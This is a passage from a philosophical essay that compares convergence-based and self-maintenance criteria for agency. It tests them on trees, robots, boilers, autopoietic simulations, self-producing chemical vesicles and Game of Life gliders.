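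Flint imagines the tree in a sealed region 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil below and suitable air above. The target set is all the arrangements of atoms in which the tree has grown as large as it can. Branches can fork in many ways, so there are many such arrangements, but they are a tiny fraction of all the ways the same atoms could be arranged. The basin includes every arrangement that contains a viable tree, even if it is only a seed. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but the tree keeps growing. Flint adds that a tree cut through at the base will sprout a new trunk, which is true of willows and oaks, though not of most pines. When he wrote the essay in 2020, he knew of no man-made system that could recover from such severe damage or gather resources so flexibly.

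The tree is far more robust than the robot, which a single cut wire may disable. Flint does not explain why he nevertheless counts the robot, and not the tree, as an agent, and the critical review beneath his essay faults him for never saying how goal-directed agents differ from other optimizing systems. His reason is probably duality, since a tree, unlike the system of robot and vase, has no separate part that does the optimizing.

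Flint rejects two candidates for the tree's engine. Natural selection may explain how such a tree came to exist, but it doesn't drive this particular tree to grow. The tree's DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and since every cell has its own copy, altering a few copies makes little difference to the tree.

He also warns that people look for a central mind with central intentions only because they imagine their own minds are like that. If he is right, the lack of a separate controller is a poor reason to deny that the tree is an agent.

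The self-maintenance criterion reverses the ranking. The robot meets only one of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions, interactional asymmetry, because it systematically changes how it interacts with the vase by gripping, lifting and releasing it. It fails the individuality condition because its parts do not produce one another, and whether its charging dock counts as part of it depends on an engineer's convenience. It also fails the normativity condition, since its survival does not depend on where the vase is.

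The tree is an individual in the required sense. It makes its own wood, bark and leaves, and it replaces much of what it loses. Its parts are also precarious, since a leaf withers when cut off and the roots starve without leaves. This gives the tree norms of its own, so drought and deep shade are bad for it whether or not anyone wants it to live.

Interactional asymmetry is less obvious in a tree, because most of what happens to a tree seems to be caused by its surroundings. The table of examples in *Defining Agency* does not include a plant. A tree that sways in the wind or warms up in the sun is not the source of what is happening, just as a kitten is not the source when its mother keeps it warm. The pores in the tree's leaves are a better candidate. A leaf takes in carbon dioxide and loses water through these pores. When the tree is short of water, it produces a hormone that makes the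 cells around each pore go slack, and the pore closes. The tree has then changed how it exchanges gases with the air, in a way that depends on its own state and helps to keep it from drying out. A gliding bird similarly changes how it interacts with the air when it tilts a wing.

The regulation also has to come from the system as a whole. The pores meet this requirement reasonably well, because how far they open depends on the light, the carbon dioxide in the leaf and the water supply in the rest of the plant. The thermostat doesn't meet it, because it switches the heater on at 19 °C regardless of the heater's condition.

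So the tree meets all three conditions when it exchanges gases, but not when it sways. Many people will find it odd to call a tree an agent, and this counts somewhat against the criterion because its conditions were derived from the ordinary use of words.

The two criteria also disagree about the tree's goal. In Flint's description, the tree is heading for its full size. Under the self-maintenance criterion, its basic norm is to stay alive. A bonsai can live for centuries while a gardener's pruning keeps it far below its full size. In Flint's terms, the gardener keeps disturbing the system, so it never reaches its target set, but under the self-maintenance criterion the bonsai has been doing well throughout.

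Machines do better when the test is reaching a fixed target. This fits Canguilhem's view, as Nahas reports it, that a machine is in one sense more purposive than an organism because it has a single, rigid purpose. In an organism, one organ may take over the work of another, and the organism can adopt new norms when its circumstances change.

### Whether a lent goal can become one's own

Flint does not need to say whose goal a target is. In his view, there is often no answer to which part of a system is doing the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Jonas believed there was an answer and that the cyberneticians had missed it.

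Jonas imagines a pilot steering a ship. The purpose is the pilot's, and the ship is a means to it. He then replaces the pilot with a feedback mechanism. On the cybernetic view, the purpose now belongs to the whole assembly of sensors, steering gear and ship. Jonas thought this was absurd, since nobody had supposed that the ship shared in the purpose while the pilot was aboard. In *Naturalized Teleology*, Sachs (2023) agrees with Jonas that feedback cannot account for the purposes of living things. Sachs retells the example with a torpedo, and gives as part of Jonas's reason that the regulator, like the rest of the machine, cannot resist decay. The purpose must therefore belong to somebody else. If a human pilot is only following orders, we have to look to the commander, and keep looking until we find a person who has ultimate concerns of their own.

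Jonas made much the same argument about identity. A ship whose crew has replaced every plank is still the same ship because people remember it and go on treating it as the same, so its identity depends on theirs. Their own identity cannot come from others in this way, and Jonas describes it as "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Barandiaran and colleagues quote this passage just before their regress argument.

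Both arguments show that lent purposes or identities require a lender who already has some, but not that the borrower can never come to own what was lent. A woman may have become a doctor only because her parents pushed her into it, and at forty the ambition can still be entirely hers. The tree is an even harder case for Jonas. Natural selection shaped the way it grows, yet nobody concludes that the growth serves natural selection's purposes instead of the tree's. If a goal that came from outside could never be a system's own, the tree would lack goals of its own just as the robot would.

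Barandiaran and colleagues concede that social norms come partly from outside the individual, but they require the individual to internalize such a norm, act on it and succeed or fail. They add that the outcome has some effect on the individual.

The case against the robot must therefore be that missing the target makes no difference to it, not that a programmer set the target. Requiring only that a miss have "some effect" on the robot is too weak, because a robot that learns from its mistakes will alter its own program whenever it puts the vase in the wrong place. The paper's stricter requirement, given elsewhere, is that something must put the agent's identity in jeopardy, if only indirectly, through an imbalance that would lead to a more direct threat if the agent did nothing. A learning robot that misplaces a thousand vases may end up with a very different program, but its mistakes don't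 put it in danger of ceasing to exist.

Changing the stored instructions in each system shows the same difference. The robot loses nothing when someone changes its stored target. A mutation that stops a seedling from making chlorophyll also changes stored instructions, but the seedling does not acquire the goal of being white, and it dies when the food in the seed runs out.

Nahas makes a related objection to the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who in 1974 attributed the goal-directedness of organisms to a genetic program. If the program alone set the goals, a disastrous mutation would not be a malfunction, because the altered program would contain new goals. The standard that makes the mutation a disaster has to come from the living plant's needs.

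Jonas had another reason for crediting organisms with purposes, and it is more open to doubt. He believed that physics alone would never reveal a purpose in anything, and that people recognize purposes in other living things because they know from the inside what it is to be alive. In *Projection or encounter?*, Hverven and Netland (2021) reconstruct from his work the idea that evolution makes it implausible that only humans have purposes. A sceptic can reply that living observers might still be reading purposes into a tree.

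Sachs thinks that a scientific account can do without this part of Jonas's case. Organisms and thermostats both involve loops of cause and effect. In a thermostat, the temperature affects the switch, the switch affects the heater and the heater affects the temperature. An organism's loop also produces and repairs its own parts, whereas the thermostat's loop does neither. If that difference is enough to explain why an organism has needs, nobody has to consult their own experience to find out whether a tree has them.

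Many boilers have frost protection, which brings them a little closer to having a goal of their own. The burner fires when the water inside cools to about 5 °C, so that the pipes do not freeze and burst. An engineer chose that setting, but it depends on the freezing point of water, which nobody chose. More importantly, a failure would damage the boiler itself, whereas a cold living room only bothers the people in it. In that respect the boiler has a better claim than the vase robot to a norm of its own. It still has much less of a claim than the tree, because it follows a fixed rule, its pipes corrode whether or not the burner fires, and it cannot repair a burst pipe.

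## The smallest self-producing cell, simulated and built

Maturana and Varela defined living things by their ability to produce their own parts. A boiler with frost protection lacks this ability, since it can keep its pipes from freezing but cannot make them. In 1974, Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of about the simplest system that could produce its own parts, and chemists have since made membranes that produce more of themselves in a flask.

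Maturana and Varela call living things machines, meaning only that the relations between the parts explain the whole, without any vital force. They define an *autopoietic machine* by three conditions. First, it is a network of processes that make, transform and destroy components, as a cell's chemical reactions do. Second, the components must interact in ways that keep regenerating the network, as enzymes do when they speed up the reactions that make more enzymes. Third, the components must make the machine a distinct thing in the space where they exist by marking out the region in which the network operates, as the membrane does in a cell.

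A *homeostatic* machine keeps some variable within limits, as a thermostat and its room do with temperature. Autopoietic machines are a special case in which that variable is the machine's own organization.

Maturana and Varela contrast the cell with a car and a crystal. A car runs on linked processes too, but none of them makes car parts, which come from a factory. A crystal has no such processes, and the relative positions of its components are enough to define it. A cell's components also have positions, but these keep changing and do not make it a cell. Maturana and Varela add that if the processes stop, the relations of production vanish. Frozen embryos are an awkward case for this view. Clinics keep them for years in liquid nitrogen, where practically no chemistry takes place, and then thaw them alive. One could reply that the embryo stops being autopoietic and later starts again, but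 then its structure alone must have preserved whatever was needed to restart it.

A car is an *allopoietic* machine, which produces something other than itself. An observer has to decide what belongs to it by choosing what to count as its inputs and outputs, whereas an autopoietic machine sets its own boundary. Maturana and Varela also write that an autopoietic machine subordinates all changes to keeping its own organization. The verb "subordinates" is surprising because it suggests purpose, which they had rejected.

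Their claim that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs seems strange, since cells take in sugar and give off waste. They mean that an outside event can set off a change in the cell, but the cell's own make-up determines what that change will be. A brewer can accurately describe yeast as a device for turning sugar into alcohol, but this description leaves out what makes the yeast alive.

### A test in six steps

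Varela, Maturana and Uribe turned the definition into a key, like the ones that botanists use to identify plants. Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, sets it out step by step. A candidate has to pass all six steps:

1. It has a boundary that an observer can identify by interacting with it. Without one, there is nothing to describe.
2. It has components. An unanalysable whole is not autopoietic.
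3. It is a mechanistic system, meaning that the properties of the components give rise to relations that determine how the components interact and change.
4. The components of the boundary form it by interacting preferentially with one another. Otherwise the observer is drawing the line.
5. Interactions among the system's components produce the components of the boundary, either from earlier components or from material that comes in through the boundary.
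6. The same is true of all the other components. The only exceptions are permanent components that nothing in the system produces but that are necessary for producing others.

A workplace made up of a desk, pen and lamp fails at the fourth step. A virus fails at the fifth, because the infected cell makes the virus's protein coat. A mule passes, although it is almost always sterile, because none of the steps involves reproduction. Varela, Maturana and Uribe thought biologists had put too much weight on reproduction and so neglected the question of what makes a living system a whole.

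Varela later shortened the key to three requirements. The system must have a boundary that lets only some substances through, it must produce that boundary from within, and the boundary must enclose reactions that regenerate the system's components.

### A cell on a grid

The 1974 model is a flat grid of squares, on which three kinds of particle move about: substrate, catalyst and links. Substrate (S) is the raw material. When two substrate particles are close to the catalyst (K), they can combine into a link (L), which leaves the catalyst unchanged:

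K + 2S → K + L

A link can bond with at most two others, so links form chains. A chain of n links grows when another link joins it:

Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁

Any link can also decay back into substrate, whether or not it is part of a chain:

L → 2S

Decay returns exactly as much material as production uses, so the total never changes. When a chain closes into a ring around the catalyst, it acts as a membrane that lets substrate through but not the catalyst or the links. Substrate therefore keeps reaching the catalyst, and the links made from it stay inside.

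Bonds form only at obtuse angles, so a chain can curve but cannot double back. In one run, the first link appeared at step 1 and the first bonds at step 3. A gap remained at step 8 because bonding two neighbouring links would have made too sharp an angle. At step 16 one link decayed, the others formed new bonds, and the ring closed. Decay therefore helps to build the membrane as well as break it, so it is less odd that the definition counts destruction as part of production.

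A closed membrane soon loses a link to decay. If a loose link drifts into the gap, it bonds with the chain on either side and repairs the membrane. If none arrives in time, the catalyst and the other loose links can escape through the gap. A membrane that lasts will eventually contain none of its original links. In Maturana and Varela's terms, its organization has stayed the same through a complete change of structure.

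In the 1990s Barry McMullin of Dublin City University set out to reprogram the model in Swarm, a simulation toolkit. He checked the published algorithm for consistency and against the results printed with it, and found significant discrepancies. In *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis* (1997), McMullin and Varela identified a rule missing from the published description, which they call chain-based bond inhibition. The rule prevents loose links from bonding with one another when they are close to an existing chain. Without it, the links inside a closed membrane tend to form chains of their own, leaving few loose links to drift into a gap and repair it.

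McMullin and Varela found the rule only by reading unpublished source code for an early version of the program. For 23 years, anyone who built the model from its published description would have left out a rule that McMullin and Varela consider essential. They used the episode to argue that researchers should publish their models in full. With the rule restored, membranes formed spontaneously in the new model and persisted.

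The missing rule also limits what the model can prove, because nothing in the definition of autopoiesis determines how links should bond near a membrane. Shirt-Ediss, in a doctoral thesis on modelling simple cells, writes more generally that autopoiesis describes the overall logic of a cell but does not determine how any particular cell will behave. A modeller has to supply the specific rules. The 1974 model therefore shows that some set of rules produces a self-repairing membrane, and its programmers chose those rules to get this result.

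The catalyst is a more serious difficulty, because no reaction in the model produces it and it never decays. The model passes the sixth step of the key, published in the same paper, only because the key makes an exception for permanent components. McMullin later suggested an informal test to distinguish autopoietic systems from merely *collectively autocatalytic* ones, in which the molecules speed up one another's production so that the set keeps itself going. An autopoietic system must also produce a boundary that could separate it from an identical network next to it. McMullin applied the test to several model systems and concluded, with some hesitation, that none of them was properly autopoietic, including the 1974 model, which its authors had designed as an example of autopoiesis.

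A permanent catalyst is also a problem for the self-maintenance criterion. If the membrane falls apart completely, the catalyst remains and can keep making links until another ring closes, so the precarious membrane is produced by something that isn't precarious. Beer and Di Paolo distinguish between the aspects of a system that are hardwired and those that emerge, and the catalyst's permanence is hardwired because the programmers stipulated it.

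Naoaki Ono's later simulations, some of which Shirt-Ediss reproduces, do better in this respect because the catalysts can die out. In one of them, the supply of raw material is twice as high at the top of a grid of 128 by 128 squares as at the bottom. The first catalysts made no membrane and survived only near the top. Mutations then produced catalysts that made some membrane molecules. These spread, and their descendants eventually enclosed themselves completely. Because the membrane held in what the catalysts needed, the enclosed cells filled the whole grid, including the poorer regions where bare catalysts could not survive.

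### Whether the simulated cell produces anything

In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Uribe claimed that their simulated cell satisfied the conditions for autopoietic organization. This could mean that the program contains a self-producing system, or only that it depicts one. The difference matters to artificial life research. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) says that one of the field's two main motivations is to build artificial living things, which would serve as proof for competing claims about life.

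The definition allows both readings. Maturana and Varela write that a machine's components can be of any kind, as long as the right relations hold between them. But a concrete machine needs components that exist in the same space as the machine, and a candidate that satisfies the key is autopoietic only "in the space in which its components exist". The model's links exist on the grid, so the model could be autopoietic there even if nothing in the room where the computer stands is autopoietic.

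Physically, a link in the simulation is a number in the computer's memory. The processor makes a new link by changing a number, and it could just as easily carry out a rule that turned links into catalysts. The stored links do not help build or power the processor, and the simulated membrane does not physically hold anything in. As a physical object, the computer is allopoietic.

Real and simulated cells also differ in how they decay. Bich and Arnellos hold that autopoiesis necessarily involves intrinsic instability as well as self-production. A real membrane falls apart unless something maintains it, whereas a simulated link stays in memory as long as the power is on, and the computer has to do work to delete it.

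Margaret Boden comes to a similar conclusion in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, which examines *strong A-Life*, the view that a virtual creature could literally be alive. She distinguishes three senses of metabolism. The weakest is dependence on energy, which a running program has. The strongest requires a body that produces and maintains itself by managing its exchanges of energy, and a program has no body. Boden thinks autopoiesis resembles this last sense but is not quite the same. Autopoiesis allows for artificial life made of biochemicals but not for strong A-Life.

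Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*, also holds that chemical autopoiesis in physical space is necessary and sufficient for life. On that view, a virtual structure with the same organization as a cell is not alive.

A defender of simulated life could reply that the pattern in the computer's memory is physical too, and that it depends on the computer much as a cell depends on the laws of chemistry, which no cell makes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a self-producing system must produce everything it depends on. But a computer needs upkeep, unlike the laws of chemistry, and the simulated cell contributes nothing to that upkeep. If the power supply fails, the pattern disappears, however well the links have been repairing their membrane. The self-maintenance criterion requires a system to help keep itself in existence, and the simulated cell's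 repairs are at most a representation of such help.

### Membranes in a flask

McMullin's 2004 review of the field, *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, lists among its open problems how the computer models relate to "wet" artificial life, meaning attempts to build simple living systems from chemicals. Working with chemicals has a great advantage over simulating on a grid, because suitable molecules form closed membranes without being programmed to. A fatty acid molecule has one end that mixes with water and an oily tail that does not. In water, these molecules gather into *micelles*, tiny balls with the tails on the inside, or *vesicles*, hollow spheres in which a double layer of molecules surrounds a drop of water.

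In the late 1980s the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi, working with Varela, had the idea of making a compartment produce the molecules it consists of. His group in Zurich put an oily compound, ethyl caprylate, on top of alkaline water. The water slowly split the oil into alcohol and a fatty acid salt. Once there was enough salt, it formed micelles, which took up the oil and brought it into contact with the water, so the oil split much faster and more micelles formed. The group later did the same with vesicles.

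Stano (2020), in *From chemical autopoiesis to synthetic biology*, argues that every living thing has to form its own boundary to stay separate from its surroundings, and produce itself to remain the same thing while its molecules are replaced. The compartments in Luisi's early experiments multiplied but didn't need to replace their molecules, because no reaction was destroying the ones they had already made.

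Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi (2001), in *A Chemical Model of Homeostasis*, added a destructive reaction. Their vesicles consisted of oleic acid, the main fatty acid in olive oil, and its salt, oleate. The raw material was oleic anhydride, which is two oleic acid molecules joined together. It doesn't dissolve in water, but it attaches itself to the vesicle's membrane, where water splits it into new membrane molecules. Meanwhile an oxidizing agent, with osmium tetroxide as a catalyst, attacked the double bond in the tail of the membrane molecules and so broke the membrane down. If M is the amount of membrane material, then

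dM/dt = v_gen − v_dec

where v_gen is the rate of production and v_dec the rate of destruction. When only the first reaction took place, the amount of oleate grew and more vesicles formed. When only the oxidation took place, the amount fell until the whole system was destroyed. When the two rates were equal, production made up for destruction and the system stayed in a steady state.

A steady amount of membrane does not by itself show that the vesicles are regulating anything. Suppose that the rates are fixed at 2 units per hour each. The amount of membrane then stays wherever it happens to be. If somebody removes half of it, half is what remains, just as a satellite stays in the orbit into which it has been pushed. Suppose instead that production is fixed at 2 units per hour, but that a tenth of the existing membrane decays each hour:

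dM/dt = 2 − 0.1M

This equation has the same form as the one for the heated room, and M settles at 20 units from any starting amount. If somebody removes half the membrane, M returns to 15 units in about 6.9 hours and to 17.5 after another 6.9. This is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. But production could also rise with the amount of membrane, because the reaction takes place there. If both rates are proportional to M, the vesicles multiply until the raw material runs out or dwindle to nothing, unless the two proportions match exactly.

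Whether the same pair of reactions converges on a target depends on how each rate responds to the amount of membrane. When it does, the experimenter sets the target. In the example, doubling the supply of raw material moves the target from 20 units to 40.

*Coupled Metabolic Cycles Allow Out-of-Equilibrium Autopoietic Vesicle Replication* (Engwerda, Southworth and colleagues, 2020) describes vesicles that need a continuous supply of fuel. The membrane molecule has two oily tails, like the lipids in natural cell membranes. It forms when an oily compound called a thiol reacts with a disulfide dissolved in the water. The thiol barely mixes with water, so the reaction was slow at first. Once vesicles began to form, they sped up the reaction, and the amount of the membrane molecule rose steeply. Adding a little of the finished molecule at the start eliminated the delay.

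The researchers wanted vesicles that would persist only by being rebuilt, but the membrane was too durable. Further thiol can break it down, yet even at 40 °C with plenty of thiol, half of the membrane molecules took well over four hours to disappear. The researchers therefore added DMAP, a catalyst that helps the thiol destroy the membrane, and the half-life fell to 40 minutes.

Next, the researchers used a syringe pump to add hydrogen peroxide, the fuel, which turned a by-product of the reactions back into the disulfide. The vesicles persisted while the pump was running. After it stopped, they slowly disappeared, and 12 hours later the researchers could find no membrane molecules. Twelve hours is 18 half-lives of 40 minutes, so only about four molecules in a million would have remained if production had stopped at once. At the original rate of decay, more than an eighth would have remained.

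The vesicles became precarious only because chemists added something to make them so, but their precariousness is still real. They disappear when the fuel runs out, without anyone having to delete the molecules one by one.

Both experiments measured the total amount of membrane material in the flask. That total can stay steady because each vesicle keeps repairing itself, or because new vesicles form as old ones break up. Engwerda and colleagues also counted and sized individual particles under a microscope, but in samples taken at intervals, which do not show how long any one vesicle lasted. Autopoiesis is a property of an individual, so a steady population is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

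### What the vesicles make and what they are given

These vesicles are open to the objection that they make very little out of what chemists feed them. Needing to be fed is not itself a problem, since cells also depend on outside supplies. But a bacterium makes its own enzymes, while Engwerda and colleagues' vesicles produce their membrane molecule only with DMAP that the chemists supply, just as the programmers of the grid model supplied its catalyst.

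Luisi doubted that his group's self-reproducing vesicles fully met the last of Varela's three requirements, that the boundary should enclose reactions that regenerate the components. The vesicles' only productive reaction took place on the membrane, and the water inside played no part, so in effect they reproduced only the membrane.

In 1995, his group had enclosed an enzyme that copies RNA inside vesicles. The enzyme copied RNA while the vesicles multiplied, which looks much more like a living cell. But the vesicles could not make the enzyme, so the average amount per vesicle would halve each time their number doubled, falling to about a thousandth after ten doublings.

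The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti had worked out a more complete design, the chemoton, in 1971. *Artificial Cell Research as a Field that Connects Chemical, Biological and Philosophical Questions* (Deplazes-Zemp, 2016) treats the chemoton and autopoiesis as the two historical starting points for research on artificial cells. The chemoton has a cycle of reactions that turns nutrients into waste and produces more of its own molecules. The cycle also makes the building blocks for a membrane and for a *template*, a chain-like molecule that is copied when enough of its building blocks have accumulated. Gánti linked the amounts that the three parts produce so that they would grow in step and the cell could divide. None of the vesicles described here has all three parts producing one another.

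*A synthetic metabolic network for physicochemical homeostasis* (Pols, Sikkema and colleagues, 2019) describes vesicles containing a chain of reactions that makes ATP, the molecule that powers much of a cell's chemistry. The ATP level stayed constant even when the researchers varied how much of it the system had to use. The same reactions also let the researchers control how certain dissolved substances crossed the membrane. However, the researchers had to supply the proteins, and the vesicles could not replace them or the membrane. The vesicles therefore keep an internal condition steady without producing themselves. Engwerda and colleagues' vesicles do produce their own membrane, but they cannot adjust to a shortage of fuel.

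### Why producing a membrane is not yet acting

In 2004 the philosopher Michel Bitbol and Luisi compared a vesicle that takes up raw material for its own membrane with a micro-organism. They concluded that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient, because a living thing also needs cognition, a word Maturana and Varela used very broadly for an organism's interaction with its environment. For a cell, the lowest level of cognition is metabolism, through which it exchanges materials with its surroundings. At the next level, a cell changes its metabolism to deal with an unfamiliar molecule. Bitbol and Luisi thought that the vesicle did not reach even the lowest level.

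According to Luisi, however, Varela did not object to calling such vesicles alive, and suspected that people hesitated to do so because they still associated life with having a soul.

Even if Varela was right about life, the vesicle is not an agent by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. It has some claim to individuality, since it makes its own boundary. It also has a viability set, because it will disappear if production stays below destruction for too long. But it has no way to change its interaction with its surroundings. Raw material enters the membrane passively because oil dissolves in oil, much as water enters a cell by osmosis. A larger vesicle takes up more, but only because it has more surface. When raw material runs short, the vesicle shrinks, and nothing in it works to get more or to slow the loss. Di Paolo introduced the concept of adaptivity to describe this missing capacity.

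Ruiz-Mirazo and Mavelli (2008) simulated a cell that comes closer. Their earlier model combined the self-assembly of lipids with the reactions that make them, and its vesicles could hold steady, grow or divide. The new cell has an internal cycle of reactions that supports lipid production. It also joins amino acids into short chains, some of which lodge in the membrane and form channels. These change how easily substances can cross, so the cell's own chemistry alters the conditions of its exchange with the environment, as the third equation in *Defining Agency* requires. Whether this amounts to regulation depends on when the channels form. The cell would be doing something for itself if it made more channels because it was in difficulty, but if it made more whenever amino acids were plentiful, the channels might simply be accumulating.

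## A glider in the Game of Life, judged by both tests

The 1974 model depended on a catalyst that its programmers had made permanent. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, has no such special parts. It is played on an unlimited grid of squares, each on or off, and every square follows the same rule. An off square turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on square stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. All the squares update at the same time.

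A *glider* is a pattern of five on squares, shown here as O, that travels diagonally across the grid:

```
Start   Step 1  Step 2  Step 3  Step 4
.O..    ....    ....    ....    ....
..O.    O.O.    ..O.    .O..    ..O.
OOO.    .OO.    O.O.    ..OO    ...O
....    .O..    .OO.    .OO.    .OOO
```

At the start, the square below the middle of the bottom row has three neighbours that are on, so it turns on at step 1. It helps turn on the square to its right at step 2, which helps turn on the next square to the right at step 4. These three squares form the bottom row of a new glider, one square down and one to the right of the old one. By step 4, every square that was on at the start has turned off at least once, so the pattern has outlasted all of its original parts.

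### The glider as a self-producing network

Randall Beer has used the glider as a toy model of a living individual since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). Gliders often form spontaneously when a board starts from a random arrangement, and *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016) likens them in this respect to the simulated cell of 1974.

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer counts 22 squares as part of the glider, made up of the five on squares and the 17 off squares that touch them. He includes the off squares because the glider can only take its next step correctly if they are off. They also form the glider's boundary with the rest of the grid.

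He then treats each application of Conway's rule to a square as a process, which can turn the square on, turn it off, keep it on or keep it off. The result becomes one of the conditions for the processes in neighbouring squares at the next step, as happened when the new bottom row formed. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) presents the whole network for a glider in any surroundings. A glider can take 16 forms, because each of its two basic shapes has four orientations and a mirror image. The network contains 352 processes, or 22 for each form, and 5,912 links between them. All but 32 of the processes help to bring about others in the network, and those 32 involve squares that the glider leaves behind as it moves.

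According to Peter Turney's *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer concluded in 2015 that the glider has both the closed network and the self-produced boundary that autopoiesis requires. Beer concluded the same about the *block*, a motionless two-by-two group of on squares, and the *blinker*, a row of three that keeps switching between horizontal and vertical. Turney assumes, without proof, that every other pattern that stays still, repeats or travels also meets both requirements.

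The case for a closed network is stronger than the case for a boundary. The squares in front of the glider were off before it arrived and would have stayed off without it. In the 1974 model, by contrast, the system made the links that formed its membrane. The glider does produce some of the off squares behind it by turning them off, but the rest of its boundary is empty board that was already there.

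### Nearly 17 million surroundings

The glider's 22 squares have 24 squares immediately around them. Each can be on or off, so there are 2²⁴ (16,777,216) possible surroundings. Beer tried all of them on both of the glider's basic shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket. An undisturbed glider alternates between the two, and in the diagram it is a wedge at the start and a rocket at step 1. He counted the glider as surviving if the next step still contained a glider in any of its 16 forms.

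The wedge survived 72,440 of the surroundings, or 0.43%, and the rocket survived 22,496, or 0.13%. Beer's count completely maps what Maturana and Varela call the glider's *cognitive domain*, the set of interactions it can go through without losing its identity.

Most of the surroundings that the wedge survived still changed its form or direction. Of these 72,440 surroundings, 8,320 had no effect on the wedge, 21,112 changed its form but not its direction, and 43,008 reversed its direction.

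These figures cover a single step. Beer also let the surroundings develop by Conway's rule, with the rest of the board empty. Only 4,458 of the 72,440 still left a glider after two steps, and 2,241 after more than ten. Those 2,241 are about one in 7,500 of all the surroundings he started with.

### Targets on the same grid

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar apply the convergence criterion to the same universe. They conclude that a glider is not an optimizing system, comparing it to Flint's satellite, which doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. The block isn't one either, because it does little more than exist and is easy to destroy.

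Their example of an optimizing system is the *eater*, a small motionless pattern that can destroy a glider that hits it and then recover its shape. They compare it to a ball in a valley, with the eater alone on the board as the target. A commenter points out that the glider has to approach along a particular diagonal, so the basin is narrower than this comparison suggests.

Krakovna and Kumar also define robustness formally. Let p be a pattern, C a set of boards in which someone might place it, and P a set of target states. The pattern is robust for P within C if, for every board c in C, the run that starts with p placed in c eventually reaches a state in P. If C contains only the empty board, even a glider is robust, because it always reappears further along. A pattern looks more like an optimizing system as C grows and P shrinks, but Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size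 of either.

They originally counted dying out as a target too. A commenter objected that death isn't a small target set because there are too many ways to be dead. They replied that they meant a single state, the completely empty board, and that its basin was every board without a group of more than three on squares. The limit should be two, since a blinker has three on squares and never dies out.

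Krakovna and Kumar later withdrew the example for a different reason. Any finite pattern has empty space around it, and a few stray squares in that space will usually die out without affecting the pattern. If this made the empty board an optimizing system, every finite pattern would be one too, which they considered uninteresting. The commenter was happy to accept this result. If two distant planets will collide whatever people on Earth do, the universe as a whole converges on a collision, but this has nothing to do with the people. The commenter proposes treating causally independent parts of the system separately.

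This is the better solution. An empty region tends to stay empty, and a single state is the smallest possible target, but it would be a mistake to attribute that tendency to a nearby glider.

### One stray square

Suppose that someone turns on one extra square just outside the glider's boundary, in line with its top square:

```
Start   Step 1  Step 2  Step 3  Step 4
.O..O   .....   .....   .....   .....
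..O..   O.OO.   ..OO.   ..OO.   ..OO.
OOO..   .OO..   O..O.   ...O.   .O.O.
.....   .O...   .OO..   .OO..   ..O..
```

The extra square has no on neighbours, so it turns off immediately. But it also gives a third on neighbour to an off square in the glider's boundary, so that square turns on. Step 1 then contains the five squares of a normal glider and a sixth that should be off. At step 4, when the glider should have reappeared one square along the diagonal, there are again five on squares, but they form a *boat*, a pattern that never moves or changes.

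The convergence criterion requires a target. If the target is a glider travelling along the original diagonal, changing a single square has pushed the system out of the target's basin. If the target is widened to include every motionless pattern, the boat would count as a success. However, random boards usually settle into scattered patterns that stay still, repeat or travel. This tendency is a general result of Conway's rule and gives no reason to credit the glider with a goal.

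By Beer's standard, the glider no longer exists at step 1, because its organization has broken down. But if Turney's assumption is right, the boat is also a self-producing system, and it is debatable whether the glider died or merely changed into the boat, as a caterpillar changes into a butterfly. Beer and colleagues count any disruption of the organization as the end of the glider, but they acknowledge that they could have counted a glider that re-formed immediately as a survivor, which would have changed the viability set. This dependence on the observer's choice is awkward for the self-maintenance criterion, which requires a system to define its own individuality.

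A single stray on square ends the glider in 11 of the 24 positions around this wedge and has no effect in the other 13. In those 13 cases the stray square turns off as it would on an empty board, so the glider's survival doesn't show that it withstood a disturbance.

A single square cannot make the glider turn, wherever it is placed. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* shows that every change to the normal sequence that the glider survives requires at least two separate groups of on squares around it. For the same reason, two gliders that meet on an otherwise empty board cannot redirect each other. Each either continues its normal sequence or breaks up.

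### Self-production without robustness

If Beer is right that the glider produces itself, a pattern can produce itself without being robust. A glider rebuilds itself every four steps if nothing interferes, but one badly placed square can destroy it. Other patterns are also fragile. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) disturbed a large number of self-producing patterns by turning one or two squares on or off, and found that the patterns rarely recovered.

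The two properties can also occur together to a limited extent. If someone turns off one square of a block, that square still has three on neighbours, so it turns on again at the next step. The same relations that maintain the block also repair it. But the block does not recover if an extra square beside it is turned on, so its robustness depends on the kind of disturbance.

An empty region has robustness without self-production. It gets rid of isolated on squares, but there is no individual there to produce anything.

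Living cells usually have both closure and robustness, so it is hard to tell from cells alone whether one produces the other. The glider has a closed network of production but lacks the repair systems, reserves and responses that make a bacterium hard to kill. Its fragility suggests that a cell's robustness comes largely from these features and not from closure alone.

### Energy, decay and regulation

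A sceptic may doubt that the glider produces itself in any sense relevant to life or agency, because it uses no energy. Nothing in Conway's rule corresponds to energy, or even to a raw material like the substrate in the 1974 model. Dorin would not count the glider as alive, because it isn't chemical, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to be chemical.

A more serious problem is that the glider needs nothing from its surroundings except a clear path. Unlike a bacterium, which starves in an empty environment, it can travel forever on an empty board. Its surroundings can harm it, but it can never run short of anything, so it has no need to seek or conserve anything.

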